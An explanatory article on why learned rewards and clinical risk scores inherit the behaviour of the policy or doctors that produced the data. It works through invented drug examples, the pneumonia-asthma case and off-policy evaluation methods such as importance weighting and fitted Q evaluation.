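# How learned rewards inherit the behavior of the policy that collected the data

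## Reward, value and whose future is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program uses a numerical score, called the reward, to learn which actions to choose. In the textbook case, someone defines the reward in advance, such as a point for winning a game. In many real problems, nobody can define it, or it arrives so late that it is hard to tell which of a hundred actions led to it. Engineers then often collect records of past cases and train a model to predict the outcome that followed each action. They use the model's predictions as rewards to train a new program.

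The outcome recorded after an action depended partly on the action and partly on what the people or programs in the records did next. A score learned from these outcomes therefore reflects their habits. If the new program behaves differently after the action, the score can be too low or too high for it.

### The basic quantities

An agent (a program, a robot, a doctor) interacts with its environment in a series of steps. The state at each step is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, such as turning left in a given state with probability 0.7. The return is the sum of the rewards over all the steps. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length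 overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

Three further quantities measure how good a situation or an action is, given a policy π:

- V^π(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from state s if π chooses every action from then on.
- Q^π(s, a), the value of an action, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and π chooses every action after that.
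- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions π might take in s, so the advantage measures how much an action beats the policy's average choice.

Many formulas also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount.

The same definitions apply to language models almost unchanged. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, the state is the user's query plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and γ is 1. The value of a token is the expected final reward of the response, assuming the same model writes the rest.

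The superscript π in these formulas means that value depends on the policy. A reward has no superscript because it doesn't depend on who is acting. Winning a chess game, for example, earns one point whoever plays. But a grandmaster may win from a given position nearly every time and a beginner may nearly always lose, so the position's value is undefined until we specify who will play it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the difference between reward and value as one between ends and means. A reward expresses what a person wants for its own sake, while a state can have high value only because good things tend to follow it. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but expect them to keep her healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell why she made it,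 and what it should cook for her depends on the reason.

### Averaging what happened next

Researchers call the question of how much an action contributed to a later outcome the credit assignment problem. The simplest way to answer it from records is to find every occasion on which somebody took action a in state s, add up the returns that followed, and divide by the number of occasions:

Q̂(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) · Σ G_i

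N(s, a) is the number of times action a was taken in state s, and G_i is the return that followed the i-th time. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) gives the same formula for states.

Every G_i in the sum reflects later choices made by the data-collecting policy, β (also called the behavior policy or logging policy). As records accumulate, the average approaches Q^β(s, a). The calculation does not use π, the new policy being trained or evaluated, which the literature calls the target or evaluation policy.

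People who build such systems know this. *Transitive RL* (2025) calls what Monte Carlo estimation learns a "behavioral value function". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used the method at large scale to train robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their value model looks at the robot's situation and predicts, roughly, how many steps remain until the task succeeds. During pre-training it learned from human demonstrations, so it predicted how humans would finish the job. A half-folded shirt that a skilled operator would finish quickly would get a high value whether or not the robot could finish it. As the robot's own attempts entered the data, the predictions moved toward a mixture of human and robot performance. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator aimed at a different policy would in principle do better, but say they kept this one because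 it was simple and highly reliable. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the robot's throughput.

Methods other than averaging can also inherit the old policy's behavior. Temporal-difference learning, for example, updates the value of a state from the next reward plus its current estimate for the next state, without waiting for the end of the episode. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, tested what happens when records show states and rewards but no actions. They generated 20,000 episodes in which a fixed and rather poor policy crossed a six-by-six grid from one corner to the other. Then they ran Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that assumes the best available action at every later step. When they gave every move the same label, Q-learning had no alternatives to the recorded behavior to choose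 among, so it returned the value of the poor policy. When they supplied labels that kept the real actions apart, the same method recovered the values of the best policy from the same episodes, which shows that the records held enough information to find them.

### Two drugs and a follow-up visit

In an invented medical case, a doctor prescribes drug A or drug B and some weeks later may adjust the dose. With drug B, the patient recovers with probability 0.5 whether or not the doctor adjusts the dose. With drug A, the probability of recovery is 0.9 if the doctor adjusts the dose and 0.1 if not. The reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of recovery.

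The doctors in the records choose A and B equally often and adjust the dose 25% of the time. Both choices are independent of the patient. In 4,000 records, we would expect the following.

| First drug | Dose adjusted | Patients | Recoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| A | no | 1,500 | 150 | 0.10 |
| B | either | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Averaging over everyone who got drug A gives 600 recoveries among 2,000 patients:

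Q^β(A) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Drug B gets 0.50. The doctors' overall success rate, V^β, is 0.40, so A's advantage is −0.10 and B's is +0.10. A program that learns from these scores will prescribe B.

If the program also handles the follow-up and always adjusts the dose, drug A is worth 0.9 under that policy. The program still prescribes B because A's score was 0.60 too low, and it gives up 40 recoveries in every 100 patients as a result. The score was correct for the recorded doctors, though. If they keep doing the follow-ups, B is the better prescription, and switching everyone to B would raise their success rate from 0.40 to 0.50.

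The error can just as easily go the other way. If the recorded doctors always adjust, drug A scores 0.9 in the data. A new policy that never adjusts will prescribe A because of that score, but only one patient in ten will recover, when five in ten would have recovered on B.

For a doctor or program that adjusts with probability p, drug A is worth 0.1 + 0.8p. The error in an inherited score is therefore 0.8 times the difference between the two adjustment rates, and A overtakes B at p = 0.5. The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. If the doctors adjust 45% of the time and the new policy 55%, the score is off by only 0.08 (0.46 against 0.54) but ranks the drugs in the wrong order. If the doctors adjust 60% of the time and the new policy always does, the score is off by 0.32, but A is better either way. Drug B's score has no error, because nothing done later affects the outcome. *A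 Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a toy problem of that kind, in which the first action alone determines the return, so an action's value is the same under every later policy.

Clinical statisticians met this problem in earnest. The statistician S. A. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, considers patients who are being treated for alcohol dependence. They start on either medication or cognitive behavioral therapy, and those who respond then get telephone monitoring, with or without counselling. Suppose both starting treatments produce the same share of responders, but patients who had therapy have learned how to use counselling and benefit from it later. Therapy can then be the better first step in a strategy that goes on to offer counselling. A trial in which everyone gets the standard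 follow-up may not show this. In symbols, such a trial finds the first treatment a₁ that maximizes

E[Y | a₁, then b₂]

where Y is the outcome and b₂ is standard care. A strategy that adapts to the patient needs the a₁ that maximizes the expected outcome when the best second treatment comes next. The two agree for certain only when standard care is the sole second treatment on offer.

*A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines Q to answer the second question, assuming the best possible treatment at every later stage. Q is computed backward from the last stage. In the two-drug case, the calculation starts at the follow-up, where the better choice after drug A is to adjust, worth 0.9. That 0.9 replaces the recorded average for drug A, which now ranks above drug B at 0.5. Two analysts with the same 4,000 records can therefore correctly report different Q-values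 for drug A, 0.30 if they use the recorded average and 0.90 if they assume the best follow-up.

### Why the error is silent

Suppose someone checks the figure of 0.30 the usual way, on records that weren't used to estimate it. If those records come from the same doctors, about 30% of the patients on drug A will have recovered, so the estimate will pass the check.

Collecting more data does not help either. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 patients on drug A reduces the standard error from about one percentage point to about a tenth of a point, but the estimate stays near 0.30 and gets no closer to 0.90. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point about agents built from models of recorded behavior. The failures it studies do not come from bad prediction of the training data, so training a larger model on more of the same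 data will not fix them.

The score alone doesn't show whether a drug got 0.30 because doctors manage it badly or because it fails 70% of patients under any management.

Something similar happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy changes as it learns. The *Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment* notes that the value estimate receives no signal when the policy changes, so it has to track a target that keeps moving. One remedy in the literature is to give the value model a description of the policy as input, along with the state and action. The model can then give different values for the same state and action under different policies, which an ordinary Q-function cannot do because it takes only the state and action as input.

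Evidence about what happens under the new policy does expose the error. This evidence can come from running the new policy and recording its outcomes, as Amin and colleagues did with their robots. It can also come from the old records, if they are detailed enough. The table above lists the follow-up decision, so its first row shows the 0.90. If the clinic had stored only the first prescription and the outcome, the two rows for drug A would have merged into one, and no analysis could have separated them. Off-policy evaluation means estimating what a new policy would achieve from data that another policy collected. One common technique gives extra weight to the recorded cases where the decisions match what the new policy would have done.

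### Seeing an action and setting it

Records can also mislead about an action because observing a value is different from setting it. Conditioning on X = x means looking at the cases in which X happened to be x. Intervening, written do(X = x) in causal statistics, means setting X to x from outside. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer, where a low reading is a reason to expect rain, but not if someone set it by hand.

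*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) represents an intervention as a change to a diagram of causes. In its example, the season influences whether a garden sprinkler is on, so someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry. Switching the sprinkler on yourself tells you nothing about the season, so the calculation deletes only the arrow from season to sprinkler.

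As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, conditioning and intervening give different answers when some common cause of the action and the outcome goes unobserved or uncorrected for. Call that cause U. Then

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_u P(u | x) · E[Y | x, u]

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_u P(u) · E[Y | x, u]

If doctors had given drug A mainly to patients who looked robust, without recording that they looked robust, the patients on drug A would be unusually robust. Their recoveries would make the drug look more effective than it is, and a program that prescribed it to everybody would do worse than the records suggest.

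In the two-drug example nothing of the sort is going on. The doctors' choices had nothing to do with the patient, so conditioning on drug A and intervening to give drug A both yield 0.30. The intervention covers the prescription and leaves the follow-up to the same doctors. To arrive at 0.90 one has to intervene twice:

E[Y | do(A), do(adjust)] = 0.90

The inherited score can take the same form as the two sums above:

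Q^β(A) = Σ_a₂ β(a₂ | A) · E[Y | A, a₂]

where a₂ is the follow-up decision and β(a₂ | A) is how often the recorded doctors made it. For the new policy the weights are again wrong, but here they sit on a later action instead of an earlier fact. Douglas and colleagues class both problems as confounding and separate them along this line, with the hidden state of the past environment on one side and the policy of the future agent on the other.

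I would be a mistake to expect one cure for both.

 

Randomizing the first prescription removes the hidden common cause but doesn't change the doctors' follow-up habits. *A case study of SMART attributes* points out that a clinical trial that studies only one decision time cannot detect delayed effects or interactions between successive treatments. S. A. Murphy therefore recommends randomizing each patient again at every decision, so that some patients follow each possible sequence of treatments.

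### Four separate faults

Four things can go wrong when a score learned from records guides a new policy. First, the new policy may act differently from the one that produced the records. In the two-drug example, the records are complete and accurate, but the score of 0.30 describes doctors who seldom adjust the dose. Second, the data may lack actions the new policy would take, a problem called missing overlap. If the doctors had never adjusted a dose after drug A, the row with the 0.90 would be empty, and any figure for it would be a guess. Third, there may be a hidden confounder, an unrecorded fact that influenced both the action and its outcome. If the doctors had adjusted the dose only for patients who seemed likely to recover, the row would have data, but its 0.90 would be too high. Fourth, a value may be used as a reward. Suppose the program receives 0.9 for prescribing drug A, because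 patients on A recover that often when somebody adjusts the dose, and nothing for the recovery itself. Adjusting the dose then adds nothing to its reward, and summing such scores over many steps can count the same expected recovery more than once.

Wang and Tom list overlap (which they call positivity) and no unmeasured confounding as separate assumptions. The original two-drug records satisfy both, but 0.30 is still the wrong number for a program that always adjusts.

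Using a value as a reward is likewise a fault of its own, because it can do damage even when the value is correct. Marklund and colleagues define the mixture exactly. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − w) · r + w · V*

for some w above 0 and up to 1, where r is the true reward and V* is the value under the best possible policy. Nobody in that formula is a careless doctor. V* already assumes that every later choice is the right one, and r̂ still pays the agent for reaching a promising state whether or not it goes on to do what made the state promising.

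## Clinical risk scores that carry hospitals' treatment habits

The two-drug clinic is hypothetical, but hospitals use scores with the same structure. A clinical risk score uses what doctors know about a patient at one moment to predict a later outcome, such as death within 30 days. Developers fit it to data from past patients, whose doctors kept treating them after that moment, so the score includes the effect of that treatment. The best-documented case of an accurate score that would have been a misleading basis for a new decision rule comes from a mid-1990s research project on pneumonia.

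### Asthma and pneumonia

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) was part of a project to save money by treating low-risk patients at home and admitting only the others to hospital. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, including age, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died, but among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% died.

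*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method in the project produced readable if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Without hospital care, asthma raises that risk considerably. But hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that, in the records, they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

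The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosive patient who died than to one who survived (0.5 is guessing). On the 14,199 patients, the networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, the standard statistical method. On a second set of patients the gap was much wider, 0.86 against 0.77, but this somewhat overstates the network's advantage. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that logistic regression reached 0.83 with half the training data, and that a very simple Bayesian model reached 0.85.

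The team chose logistic regression for use on patients anyway. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have repaired the network, for instance by removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried that the network might contain other similar patterns that nobody would notice. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

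Asthma was probably not the only condition that looked safer because of how hospitals treated it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same records. It had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.84 for logistic regression. The model again linked asthma to lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

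In the notation of the previous section, the pneumonia score is V^β(s), where s is the patient's condition on arrival and β is the way the hospitals treat it. To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs to compare Q for treatment at home with Q for treatment in hospital, and V^β gives neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospitals send all asthmatics to intensive care, where 5% die, and that 25% would die at home. Their score is then 5%, less than half the average. A rule that sends home everyone who scores below 6% would send the asthmatics home, and five times as many of them would die.

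The 1997 data could not show patients' risk of death at home, because every patient in them was in hospital. The data therefore have the overlap problem as well as the inherited one. Cooper and colleagues knew about this limit and stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. As in the two-drug case, more records of the same kind would not have helped, and the neural network's error had mostly stopped falling after about 3,000 training cases anyway.

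The second set of patients did include people whom doctors had treated at home, but the problem remains. At one threshold, the 2005 network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of the 394 (1.3%) had died, gone into intensive care or suffered a severe complication. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had such an outcome. These figures don't show that 114 more people could have stayed out of hospital at no extra risk, because at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the 1.3% therefore partly measures how well hospital care works. Cooper and colleagues called the analysis preliminary.

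### Which risk?

"The patient's risk" can mean several things when treatment may start after the prediction. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four meanings and estimates the risk under each from the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The figures below are ten-year risks for a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis.

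| Target | What it counts | Risk | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | Death, with or without a transplant | 43% | Telling patients what to expect if care stays as it is |
| Death or treatment | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Planning how many patients will remain on dialysis |
| Death before treatment | Death while still without a transplant | 34% | Judging the danger of a waiting list |
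| Risk if untreated | Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% | Deciding whether to give the treatment |

The first three numbers depend on how often, and to whom, the recorded doctors gave transplants. If a new hospital gives them more freely, all three will be wrong there. Only the last number can inform the decision to start treatment, but the pneumonia project was using the first kind for that decision. The same mistake is easy to make with QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The data used to develop it excluded people who were already taking statins, but the score does not account for statins that people started later. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may prescribe statins to too few patients.

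Even when doctors know a patient's untreated risk, they also need to know how much the treatment would help, because the patients in most danger may not be the ones who benefit most.

A prediction can also mislead if its user is wrong about past treatment. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = X + N·A plus noise, where X is the patient's condition, A is the amount of treatment and N is its unknown effect. A perfectly calibrated model predicts 2 for a patient with X = 1. If past patients received an average treatment of 1, then N must be 1 and the treatment helps. A decision maker who wrongly believes the average was −1 infers from the same prediction that N is −1, and withholds a treatment they would have given without the prediction. Disclosing the historical average prevents this error.

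The plain score can still be a good score. In 2025 Krishnadas and colleagues suggested that any non-causal prediction model in psychiatry may be futile or harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, replied that this is overstated, since such models aim to predict an outcome, not to show what an intervention would do. Their reply seems right. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs the expected cost under the care people will actually get, and correcting the asthma figure would make its estimate worse. Risk under usual care also suits the main purpose for which a company collected the 1997 pneumonia records, which was to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. A plain score can even guide treatment if the people at highest risk also benefit most, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs, provided the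 score reflects what happens without the drug.

Developers often recommend their scores for more than this, though. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 Covid-19 models published by early May 2020. For 21 of them, the developers recommended the model for decisions about starting treatment but had not estimated a risk that could support such decisions. Twelve of those 21 papers did not mention treatment given after the prediction, five mentioned it but did not account for it, and four counted it as part of the bad outcome. Another seven papers were unclear about which risk they estimated. The remaining five had an analysis that matched their aim, and all of them predicted a combined outcome. None of the 33 papers estimated the risk without treatment.

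### A harmful score can look more accurate

Checking a score's accuracy once it is in use can fail to catch such mistakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. The paper defines a score as harmful for a group of patients if that group does worse once the score guides treatment than it did before, and as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

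The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to treat fewer patients, so it keeps the therapy for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. In an invented case with 100 patients of each type, 70 of those with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without treatment, while 50 of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and 30 without. The new policy lowers the number of survivors from 120 to 100 but raises the score's AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. The score separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has stopped treating the group that already had the worse prognosis.

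van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen when a patient has one yes-or-no feature x, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only one of the two groups. If the treatment helps both groups and goes to the patients with the better prognosis, the AUC never falls. To see how large the effect could be, they calculated outcomes from

P(Y = 1) = σ(b₀ + b₁x + b₂t + b₃xt)

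where t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and σ turns the sum into a probability. They varied the coefficients within reasonable ranges and compared the AUC before and after deployment. Harmful, self-fulfilling scores appeared without extreme treatment effects, and without large differences in effect between the groups. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment used no patient data, and extending the proofs to many features or to a mixed historical policy remains open.

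With the asthma score, by contrast, the AUC would have fallen, because asthmatics sent home would have died more often despite their low scores. But a falling AUC isn't a reliable sign of harm either. Suppose a hospital that treated nobody starts using a score to give high-risk patients an effective drug. Fewer of them die, so the score becomes worse at separating patients who die from those who survive, and the AUC falls because the score led to better treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that doctors may then lose trust in a useful model and stop using it.

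Good calibration doesn't show that a score benefits patients either. A score is calibrated if, among patients given a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment for any patients whom the treatment affects, so it has not changed their outcomes.

Retraining on new data can make matters worse. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients above 10%, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts that their chance is zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests withholding the model's recommended treatment from a subset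 of patients to collect cleaner data. Withholding treatment will often be hard to justify ethically.

A better test is to give the score to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with everyone else's. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial like this for the pneumonia models in 1997. It directly measures whether using the score helps, but it can be expensive and take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed.

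### Predicting under a stated treatment plan

The alternative is to estimate from the start what a patient's risk would be under a specified plan, such as "transplant now" or "no transplant". Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. When the data come from ordinary care, it requires overlap and no hidden confounders, both discussed in the previous section. It also requires that patients who followed the plan had the same outcomes they would have had if someone had assigned them to it.

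These predictions are hard to test because many patients in the records did not follow the treatment plan being evaluated. Checking only those who did gives a biased answer, since they may have been healthier or sicker than the rest. In *Prediction Under Interventions*, Keogh and Van Geloven (2024) follow each patient until they depart from the plan and then drop them. The patients who remain are given more weight to represent similar patients who left. If one in four patients with a given history keeps to the plan, each one who does counts as four. The method needs a correct model of these probabilities. In simulations that deliberately broke the method's assumptions, its results were biased, but less so than the simple check's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

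They applied the method to 43,190 people on the American liver transplant waiting list. The average predicted three-year risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes in the test data. But the model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than by their risk with one, a difference that an ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown. It put pairs of patients in the right order 75% of the time without a transplant and 56% with one, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

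In the Covid-19 review, Prosepe and colleagues used data on 22,251 Dutch hospital patients to estimate the 28-day risk of death for a 75-year-old man with two other conditions. They got 40% under current care and 39% if nobody went to intensive care. Taken literally, these estimates mean that intensive care slightly increased his risk. The researchers attribute this to facts missing from the records, including oxygen levels and breathing rate, which would have shown that the patients sent to intensive care were sicker to begin with.

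These methods are still uncommon in practice. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made predictions under intervention, none of which tested how well the predictions performed. *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score*, a 2026 plan for a lung cancer decision tool, acknowledges that the usual tests are not valid for such a tool and says the team is working with methodologists on suitable ones.

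A stated plan also covers only the treatments it names. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that developers have to choose how to handle each treatment separately, and will usually leave most as background care. The liver model's 11.7% assumes a transplant, but it also reflects the aftercare that American hospitals provided at the time. A hospital with much better or worse aftercare would need a different number.

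## Estimating a new policy's results from old data

In the liver-transplant study, patients who kept to the treatment plan counted for more, so that they also represented similar patients who had not. Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea to any policy π that makes a series of decisions. The aim is to replace β's later choices with π's.

The standard methods assume that no unrecorded factor affected both a decision and its outcome, a condition called sequential ignorability. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They think the assumption almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the recorded decisions, and they derive worst-case bounds for such data.

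### Importance weighting

The probability of a whole course of events under π is a long product. It starts with the probability of the first state. Each step then contributes the probability that π chooses the action and the probability that the environment moves to the next state. Under β, only the action probabilities are different. If we divide the first product by the second, everything about the environment cancels:

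w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / β(a_H | s_H)]

H is the number of decisions, and w is how many times likelier the record would have been under π. Importance weighting multiplies each record's return by its weight and takes the average:

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ w_i G_i

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that this estimate is correct on average if β has some chance of taking each action that π might take. The estimate requires no model of the environment, only the two policies' action probabilities.

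In the two-drug clinic, half the patients got drug A, and doctors adjusted the dose for a quarter of those. The policy "A, then adjust" does both with probability 1, so a matching record has weight (1/0.5) × (1/0.25) = 8. All other records have weight 0. One record in eight matches, and 90% of those patients recover, so the estimate is 0.125 × 8 × 0.9 = 0.9, compared with the inherited score of 0.30 for drug A.

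The estimate is noisy, however. With 4,000 records, its standard error is about 0.04, while trying the policy on 4,000 new patients would give 0.005. Trying it on about 56 new patients would be as precise as using the old records. Much of the noise comes from chance variation in how many records match. If 480 match instead of 500, the estimate drops to 0.864 even though 90% of the matching patients recovered.

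A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It gives 0.9 in both cases, with a standard error of about 0.013, but in small samples it is biased toward the old policy. With a single record whose weight is nonzero, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome. More data removes this bias.

More data does not remove the bias from a wrong β. In medicine nobody knows the doctors' exact probabilities, so analysts must estimate them. If an analyst believes doctors adjust the dose half the time, the weight becomes 4 instead of 8, and ordinary importance weighting gives 0.45 however many records there are.

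### How the noise grows with the horizon

The ratios multiply, so long sequences are much harder to evaluate than short ones. Suppose π makes ten decisions and the recorded doctors made the same choice as π one time in four at each step. A fully matching record then has weight 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, and only about one record in a million matches. A hospital with 20,000 records would almost certainly have no match, and its estimate would be zero. If one record did match and that patient recovered, the estimated probability of recovery would be about 52, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

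Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Their error bound grows with the square root of C^H / n, where C is the largest ratio π/β at any step. The problem is mild only when π stays close to β. If the largest ratio is 1.1, for example, no weight over ten steps can exceed 2.6.

One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected it. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) uses this estimator, which is also correct on average when β covers π. The remedy helps only when some rewards arrive before the last decision. If the only reward is whether the patient survives, every decision comes before it and the estimate is unchanged.

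A mismatch between the policies can sometimes help. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that a carefully chosen β can give more precise estimates of π than running π itself, for instance by producing rare but important events more often. But this requires choosing β before collecting the data, and a researcher with hospital records has to use whatever policy the doctors followed.

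### Fitted Q evaluation

Requiring whole sequences to match wastes a lot of information. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which the data-collecting policy picks between the actions at random. A moderate number of records is enough to learn each action's average reward, and therefore what a policy that always picks the first action would earn. Importance weighting still needs records in which the data-collecting policy happened to pick the first action every time.

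The shortcut works because the state contains everything that matters for the future. How a patient reached a state is then irrelevant, so an analyst can join the early part of one patient's record to the later part of another's.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does this by cutting the records into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. It then fits a Q-function over and over, using the previous round's function in the target for the next:

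Q_new(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · Q_old(s′, a′)

The action a comes from the records, but the next action a′ comes from π. In the clinic, if π always adjusts the dose, the target for the first decision is 0.9 for all 2,000 patients on drug A, including the 1,500 whose dose nobody adjusted. If β replaces π in the formula, the target returns to the inherited score of 0.30.

FQE needs enough examples of each state and action that π would encounter, but they can come from different patients. This usually makes it much less noisy than importance weighting over long horizons. However, FQE can be biased if the state leaves out something relevant, which makes it invalid to join different patients' records, or if the analyst fits the wrong kind of function for the problem.

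That second bias can be severe. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that FQE can diverge, with its estimates growing without bound, even with unlimited data and a set of candidate functions that includes the correct one. Each round fits the output of the previous round, so the set has to contain the one-step update of *every* function in it, a condition called Bellman completeness. A more flexible model can make the problem worse because it adds functions whose updates must also be in the set.

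Jiang and Xie also give an exact formula for the error in the final estimate. If f is the fitted Q-function, then

estimated value − true value = average of (f − its one-step update) / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states and actions that π would visit. The records allow an analyst to check f mainly where β went. A function can therefore fit the records very well and still be badly wrong about π, and with γ = 0.95 the formula multiplies the average discrepancy by 20.

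### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimators start from a model such as the one FQE produces and use importance weights to correct it. Without discounting, the version that Hanna and colleagues use gives each record the value

V̂(s₁) + Σ_t w_t · [r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's values under π, and w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t. The bracketed term is the difference between what the model predicted and what happened one step later.

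Suppose the model wrongly gives "A, then adjust" a value of 0.6. In the 500 matching records, the outcome is on average 0.3 better than predicted. The correction is 0.125 × 8 × 0.3 = 0.3, which brings the estimate to 0.9. If instead the model is right but the analyst uses a weight of 4, the average prediction error is zero, so the wrong weight has no effect on the average. *PERRY* (2025), which develops confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation, describes this as a guarantee that holds when either the weights or the model is inaccurate, but not both.

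| Method | Both right | Wrong weight (4) | Wrong model (0.6) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Model alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

These are averages over many possible sets of records. A good model reduces the noise, because the weights then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole returns. But the estimator still uses the weights, and Jiang and Xie note that doubly robust estimators have broadly the same trouble with long horizons as importance weighting.

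### If nobody ever adjusted the dose

None of these methods can recover information that is missing from the data. Suppose the recorded doctors prescribed drug A to 2,000 patients and adjusted the dose for none of them. Every record then has weight 0 under "A, then adjust". Ordinary importance weighting gives an estimate of 0, as if no patient would recover, and weighted importance sampling divides zero by zero. FQE produces a number, but it is just the model's output for an action that is absent from its training data. The doubly robust estimate is the same number, because there are no matching records to correct it.

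The last two cases are more dangerous because the output looks like an ordinary estimate. Calculating the weights anyway is a useful check. They should average about 1, and an average far below 1 means the records contain too little of what π would do.

An analyst can fill the gap with an assumption. If recovery rises in a straight line with the dose, for example, results at two doses determine the result at a third. Jiang and Xie show that this kind of structure can greatly reduce the coverage a method needs. But the analyst cannot use the records to check whether the straight line holds at a dose that nobody gave.

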